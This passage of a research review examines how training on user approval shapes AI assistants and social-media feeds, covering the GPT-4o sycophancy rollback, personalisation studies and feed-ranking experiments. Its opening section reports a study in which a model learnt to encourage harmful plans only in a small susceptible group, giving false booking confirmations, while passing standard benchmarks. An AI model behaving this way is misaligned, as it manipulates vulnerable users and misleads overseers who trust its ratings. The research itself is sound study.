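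Not all real users would reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible in the therapy-style conversations. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learnt to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

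Some invented numbers show why training leads there. Each figure is the chance of a thumbs-up.

| What the model does | Other users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.788 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful plans | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

An assistant gets the highest average rating by encouraging only the susceptible users, whereas encouraging everyone would lower ratings sharply. The gain over sound advice is only 0.014, so a developer watching the average would see what looked like a slight improvement.

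Standard tests missed the problem too. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement with the user). Those benchmarks do not contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learnt to talk users out of booking instead.

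How far this result applies to real assistants depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. The researchers decided what those users would reward and, in the main experiment, described their vulnerability in the background notes. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the notes did not call anyone gullible, but the model still needed some way to tell the groups apart. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained this way will learn to exploit a susceptible minority if it can recognise them. It can't show how many real people would reward harmful encouragement, or whether a model could identify them from their messages.

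Later work with real users has found milder effects. The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on hearts became gushing and less helpful, and its safety score fell somewhat, but they did not report the extreme behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced. They also did not test whether the chatbot treated susceptible users differently, so their averages could hide such a difference. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several behaviours over several periods instead of a single reaction, which makes it easier to notice when a model has learned a shortcut to one of them.

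### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought that user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term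 feedback.

Before launch, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and based its decision on the users' response. As with the crisps and the feeds, people's approval in the moment was a poor guide to what they would want on reflection.

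This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report testing the update without the ratings reward. It changed the model that everyone used, so the problem did not depend on personalisation. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

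### Do people's ratings favour agreement?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people reward agreement even when it is wrong. The researchers scored the agreeableness of responses in three large collections of human choices between AI answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. In all three, the most common result was that the two answers tied on agreeableness, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

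Whether raters favour agreeable answers seems to depend on who the raters are. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users of an open website. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the more agreeable answer to such claims lost slightly more often than it won. Training on users' own votes may therefore carry more risk than training on annotators' judgements. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of these choices, and the two collections differ in their questions as well as their raters.

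### What a profile does to the answer

The same study tested personalisation separately by giving 14 models messages containing doubtful claims, with or without a one-paragraph profile of their invented sender. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect did not come simply from adding a description of a person. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

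*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used data from 38 US students who asked a chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then had five models respond to ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person was at fault.

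| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |

Giving the models the full conversations instead of a profile had much smaller effects on the top three, of 2 to 12 points, but raised Llama's rate by 25 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the profile's contents. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction. All these models are more than a year old, and they differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular assistant.

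The study also tested framing. Two of the models explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Giving the models a student's conversations made no significant difference overall. But where a model could infer the student's politics accurately, its explanations moved about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to them on a four-point scale. Two students with opposing views could then ask the same neutral question and each get an explanation that leaned their way.

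These experiments compare the same model with and without personal information, so they isolate the effect of personalisation from any change in training. But developers routinely train assistants on people's preferences, so the experiments don't show that personalisation would have this effect in a model that had never learnt from human approval. An already agreeable model may simply be using the profile to work out what to agree with. Researchers could check this by training two versions of a model, one with a reward for user approval and one without, and testing each with and without profiles.

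### Who gets worse answers?

An assistant can serve some people worse by leaving things out, even if it doesn't agree with everything they say. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 100 open-ended requests for advice on behalf of 50 varied personas. They pooled the suggestions, had a language model mark which ones would be useful to each persona, and checked how many of these the answers included. On average, the models included 81% of the useful suggestions when they had no profile of the persona and 43% when they had one.

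The useful options that went missing varied with the persona's gender, age and physical health, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were following stereotypes. Profiles also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on standard maths and knowledge questions, where the user's identity is irrelevant. The loss of options is more worrying because users can't easily notice a missing suggestion, whereas they can check a sum. However, a shorter list may be easier to use. Human reviewers also agreed with the language model's marking only 84% of the time, and the study didn't test what happened when real people followed the advice.

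Jain and colleagues found no significant differences in sycophancy by gender or political views, but their sample of 38 students was too small to rule out moderate differences. How people write may also affect sycophancy. In tests without profiles, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from writers who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from writers who seemed open to it. People who have become overconfident through selective learning may therefore get less correction than people who already have doubts.

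### Advice that moves people without impressing them

A sycophantic assistant shifts towards the user's views, but personal information can also help an assistant change those views. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought. No ranking was objectively correct.

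The researchers independently varied two kinds of personalisation, each used with half the participants. In one, the AI tied its arguments to details such as the participant's job, income, household and values. In the other, it matched its conversational style to the participant's personality. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| **Arguments tied to circumstances** | | |
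| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted its performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Felt influenced by it (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| **Matched conversational style** | | |
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% |

When the AI tied its arguments to people's circumstances, they were more likely to change their ranking, and their rankings moved closer to the AI's. Their trust in the AI and their opinion of its correctness did not detectably rise. The experiment was large enough to make differences of more than 0.4 standard deviations in those opinions unlikely, but it could not rule out smaller ones. Matching the style had no significant effect on decisions after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the influence, although participants noticed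 it.

However, participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company moved towards the one the AI promoted by the same amount with or without the personal details. Nobody invested real money. The AI was also following instructions to persuade, so the experiment tests personalised argument, not training on user approval.

People who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors felt more influenced than advanced investors and experts (5.14 versus 4.29). They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% versus 38.6%), but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rahman and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory. It concerns susceptibility to the AI's advice in general, and they found no reliable evidence that personalisation worked better on people with less expertise.

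## What happens when the ranking objective is changed?

The largest test of ranking feeds by something other than predicted engagement is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of 9,386 American adults on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 election. The team tested three rankings from a competition it held, which a panel of academics judged, and two that it chose itself.

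### Five alternative rankings

The first two rankings below reordered posts and comments that the platforms had already picked. The other three brought in new posts.

- Uprank Bridging sorted items by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same average but subtracted points for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and for toxicity, such as insults and threats.
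- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the parties, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the subjects in each person's feed. These made up at most 15% of the feed.

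The second ranking's formula was:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Suppose a heartfelt but angry post scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.4 for each of the two negative qualities, while a milder post scores 0.4 for bridging and 0.1 for each negative quality. Uprank Bridging puts the angry post first. The penalties subtract half of each negative score, so the angry post falls to 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the milder one to 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.3, which puts the milder post first.

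X's Community Notes chooses which fact-checks to show using bridging-based ranking in the usual sense, which favours items approved by both sides. The consultation tool Polis uses it for participants' statements, and Meta once used it as a signal for ranking comments. None of these examples involves ranking a main feed. Diverse Approval comes closest, but it relied on a language model's predictions of what each side would like, and the team did not systematically check those predictions.

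### Effects on attitudes and use

Across the five rankings together, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, with a 95% range of about 0.003 to 0.051. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, but this result alone is not significant at the usual threshold, since its range runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1. People became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about equal amounts, though neither change is significant by itself. Anyone who wants partisans to like each other more would count only the added warmth towards the other party as progress.

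Participants' self-reported experience on the platforms worsened by 0.038 SD. They reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. The evidence for this decline is stronger than for the fall in polarisation. With eight survey outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. The published figures imply a p-value of roughly 0.002 for experience and 0.02 for polarisation.

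The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. In the news test, people judged whether headlines described real events from the past month. The result is consistent with a change of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Even Add News, which the team designed to inform people, did not detectably raise their scores.

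Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.2 on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). People averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X.

The usage figures that Stray and colleagues present as averages over all five rankings probably describe only the two Uprank rankings. On every platform, they match the study's separate estimate for those two combined to within 0.001 minutes. A simple average of the five individual estimates gives smaller changes: −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

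In the table, bold figures are significant at the 5% level. Polarisation and experience are in SD, and use is in minutes a day.

| Ranking | People | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook use | X use | Reddit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
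| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | 1,444 | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates show a fall in polarisation, but the experiment was too small to say which ranking worked best. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation and cut use of X by about 17%, which gives little support to bridging-based ranking in the usual sense. In the 2024 figures from Burton and colleagues' laboratory test, ranking by real votes from both sides produced less agreement than a random selection, though the University of Copenhagen summary of the newer version reports more consensus in some cases.

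The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, does not explain why use of X rose. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had promoted infuriating content so heavily that participants found the new feeds a relief. The ranking that penalised outrage and insults raised use of X most, which fits this idea. But Diverse Approval, which favoured posts that both sides would like, lowered use of X.

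Stafford also infers that the platforms' own algorithms are polarising by default. The experiment can't show that, because it compared those algorithms with rankings that added or promoted constructive material, not with an unranked feed.

### Which participants changed

Polarisation fell about as much among Democrats (0.026 SD) as among everyone else (0.032 SD), so the sample's leftward lean probably did not distort that result much. The average effect on news knowledge was almost zero, but it combined a fall of 0.15 SD among non-Democrats with a non-significant rise of 0.05 SD among Democrats. The study compared eight outcomes by party, race and sex, which makes 24 chances of a false positive, but a difference this clear would still be unlikely to arise by luck. In a sample with equal numbers of both groups, the average would have been about −0.05 SD. Stray and colleagues don't explain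 why the rankings might have left non-Democrats less well informed.

Experience worsened mainly among Democrats, by 0.05 standard deviations compared with 0.015 for non-Democrats. Total use of the three platforms fell by about 0.7 minutes a day among non-Democrats and hardly changed among Democrats.

Polarisation did not fall significantly among people who had not used X on their computers before the experiment (estimate −0.015 SD, range about −0.05 to +0.02). X could be responsible for much of the overall effect, but this result is also compatible with an equal effect on every platform.

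### How far to trust the result

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 completed the final survey. People with the new rankings answered later surveys at almost the same rate as the control group, and similar characteristics predicted answering in both groups. Dropout is therefore unlikely to have created the effects, though the results may not apply to people like those who dropped out.

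The experiment ran for six months, but the last survey took place in mid-January. The two Uprank rankings had started in early September and the other three in October, so the figures on attitudes cover three to four and a half months of the new feeds. In its account, the team calls the effects of a ranking change permanent and potentially compounding. The published results support only the weaker claim that an effect was still detectable while the new feeds were in place.

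The extension recorded only desktop use, so people may have made up some of the lost Facebook time on their phones, where they would have seen the platform's ordinary ranking.

### Hiding toxic posts

A simpler change is to remove hostile material and leave the rest of the feed alone. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this with a browser extension in the summer of 2022 (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 people over six weeks, and hid nothing for another 351. Software estimated the share of human raters who would call each text toxic, and the extension hid every text with an estimate above 30%. This removed 6.6% of the content the platforms would have shown and cut average toxicity by 73%.

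| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent (minutes a day) | −1.3 (−9%) | −0.4 (not significant) | −0.6 (−7%) |
| Adverts shown | −27% | −6% | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | Not measured |

Participants whose feeds had toxic posts hidden also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites that the extension did not filter, mostly other social media. This replaced much of the time they stopped spending on the filtered platforms. Those platforms were worse off because they lost user time, but people who read the participants' posts also benefited from the filtering because those posts became less toxic.

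Less use doesn't necessarily mean that participants were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. There was also some evidence that they wanted more money to read posts like the hateful one again, which suggests that they disliked the posts even though they engaged with them more. A post that was only profane had no such effect, and people found it more entertaining than a milder version. A filter that treats hateful and profane posts alike therefore removes some posts that people enjoy.

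Other trials found smaller drops in engagement. Nextdoor's filter did not significantly change use, but it had little to remove from most feeds. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down on X, people reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, against 4.96%. Neither difference was significant, but the study was small and its estimates pointed towards lower engagement.

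### Would the effects be larger on a whole platform?

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them, because the platform could change feeds on phones, less polarised people would share less polarising material, and writers would adapt to what the ranking rewarded.

The argument about phones is plausible because the extension altered only a few minutes of use a day. But the effect may not grow in proportion to exposure. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, removing nearly all hostile posts changed feelings no more than adding about a quarter.

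Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' results support the second reason. Participants who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts themselves, so if a whole platform made the change, their readers would see less toxicity too. On Bluesky, though, a feed with less toxicity and outrage had no clear effect on what participants posted.

None of these experiments tested the third reason, and writers might adapt in unhelpful ways. The Challenge team dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly rewarded long comments. On a platform that used it, people would have learnt to write longer comments, whether or not they had more to say.

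The effects could also be smaller because people can take their attention to sites that haven't changed, as the participants with filtered feeds did, and because an effect found in one period may not hold in another. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for every user, extending the change that Gauthier and colleagues tested on a sample of X's users. In the simulation, retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average, but rose in about a third of the months. The simulation measured engagement, not attitudes, so it can't show whether polarisation would fall further.

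Short interventions, such as watching an advert or talking to someone, narrow the gap in warmth by an average of 5.4 degrees, over three times the Challenge's figure, but the effect wears off. A ranking needs no repeated effort from users, so even a small effect could matter if it lasts. Members of the team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people on Bluesky and related apps choose prosocial feeds. This would show how the rankings work on phones, though people who choose such a feed may differ from those who don't.

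### Letting readers steer

A platform can let users adjust the ranking instead of choosing a better target for everyone. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this on 102 Americans recruited in late 2021. Everyone voted 30 political articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half could also see the political position the system had inferred for them on each of 11 topics and change it with sliders.

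The researchers scored extremeness from 0 for neutral articles to 2 for the most partisan, and divided participants into thirds by how extreme their initial recommendations were. In the middle and highest thirds, extremeness fell by 0.43 and 0.40 respectively for people with sliders, and changed little for people without them. In the lowest third, it rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell by 0.12 without. The sliders therefore helped people reach the level of partisanship they preferred, which for some was higher than where they began.

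On a scale from 0 to 1, the diversity of political positions fell by 0.17 in the group with sliders and 0.16 in the group without. Extremeness and diversity can fall together. For example, a list split evenly between moderately liberal and moderately conservative articles scores 1 for extremeness and 0.43 for diversity, but both scores drop to 0 if the reader moves every slider to the centre and gets only neutral articles. The sliders made people more aware of how one-sided their recommendations were. With about 17 people in each third of each group, none of the differences in extremeness would remain statistically significant after the researchers' correction for multiple tests.

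Users tend to like having control, though they may not use it to seek variety. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd rated their satisfaction at 5.7 when they could describe what they wanted in plain language, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary interface. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial of a recommender with an optional diversity mode. People clicked on 65–67% of standard recommendations, while the rate in diversity mode began at 62% and declined slightly. The paper concludes that diversity works best as an option, but this does little for people who never switch it on, who may be the ones with the narrowest feeds.

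### A change that worked backwards

A ranking change can also have the opposite of its intended effect if the system learns from people's responses to it. Luo and colleagues studied a sleep-reminder campaign that was meant to reduce late-night viewing but raised it by 14.75%, even though it changed at most about one in 400 of the videos a user received in a day. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

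The campaign also changed the mix of subjects. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations rose 3.9% for games and fell 0.9% for civic news and 1.3% for current affairs. These are relative changes, so civic news went from 4.85% to about 4.80%. Since people were watching more in total, they probably saw about as much news as before. The larger harm was lost sleep, assuming that people who watched more between 1 and 5 a.m. slept less.

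Measuring only clicks on the reminders would have missed all of this. The "diversified extremity" feed on Bluesky had a similar but milder side effect, because penalising very active accounts also removed some constructive posts.

### Do engagement and the social outcomes conflict?

The Challenge's results suggest that reducing polarisation does not necessarily reduce engagement, because the rankings that reduced polarisation the most did not reduce use the most. "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had the largest effects on polarisation, and reduced total use of the three platforms by an estimated 0.03 and 0.06 minutes a day. "Diverse Approval" and "Uprank Bridging" had the smallest effects and reduced use by 0.30 and 0.26 minutes. The estimates are imprecise, so either of the two more effective rankings could still have reduced use by up to about 4%.

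The conflict is clearer when a platform removes what people respond to without replacing it with something equally absorbing. Hiding toxic posts cut use of Facebook. Random delivery in India reduced views of toxic posts but reduced time on the app even more. Mulder and colleagues found that sets of differently framed opinion pieces drew fewer clicks than the most relevant pieces.

Changes in time spent can also understate how much revenue a platform could lose. Hiding toxic posts cut time on Facebook by 9% but cut the number of adverts shown by 27%. The Challenge left adverts in place and does not report how many adverts people saw, so its effect on revenue is unknown. Add News barely changed total use but made people's reported experience worse, so steady use does not mean that users lost nothing.

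Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had the best results of the changes tested here. It reduced polarisation slightly, had no significant effect on reported experience and increased use of X, but it reduced desktop time on Facebook by about 7%. X could apparently have made its feed less polarising and gained engagement, while Facebook would have lost a modest amount. Facebook's loss might be smaller if rival platforms made the same change, because people would have fewer places to find what Facebook had stopped promoting.
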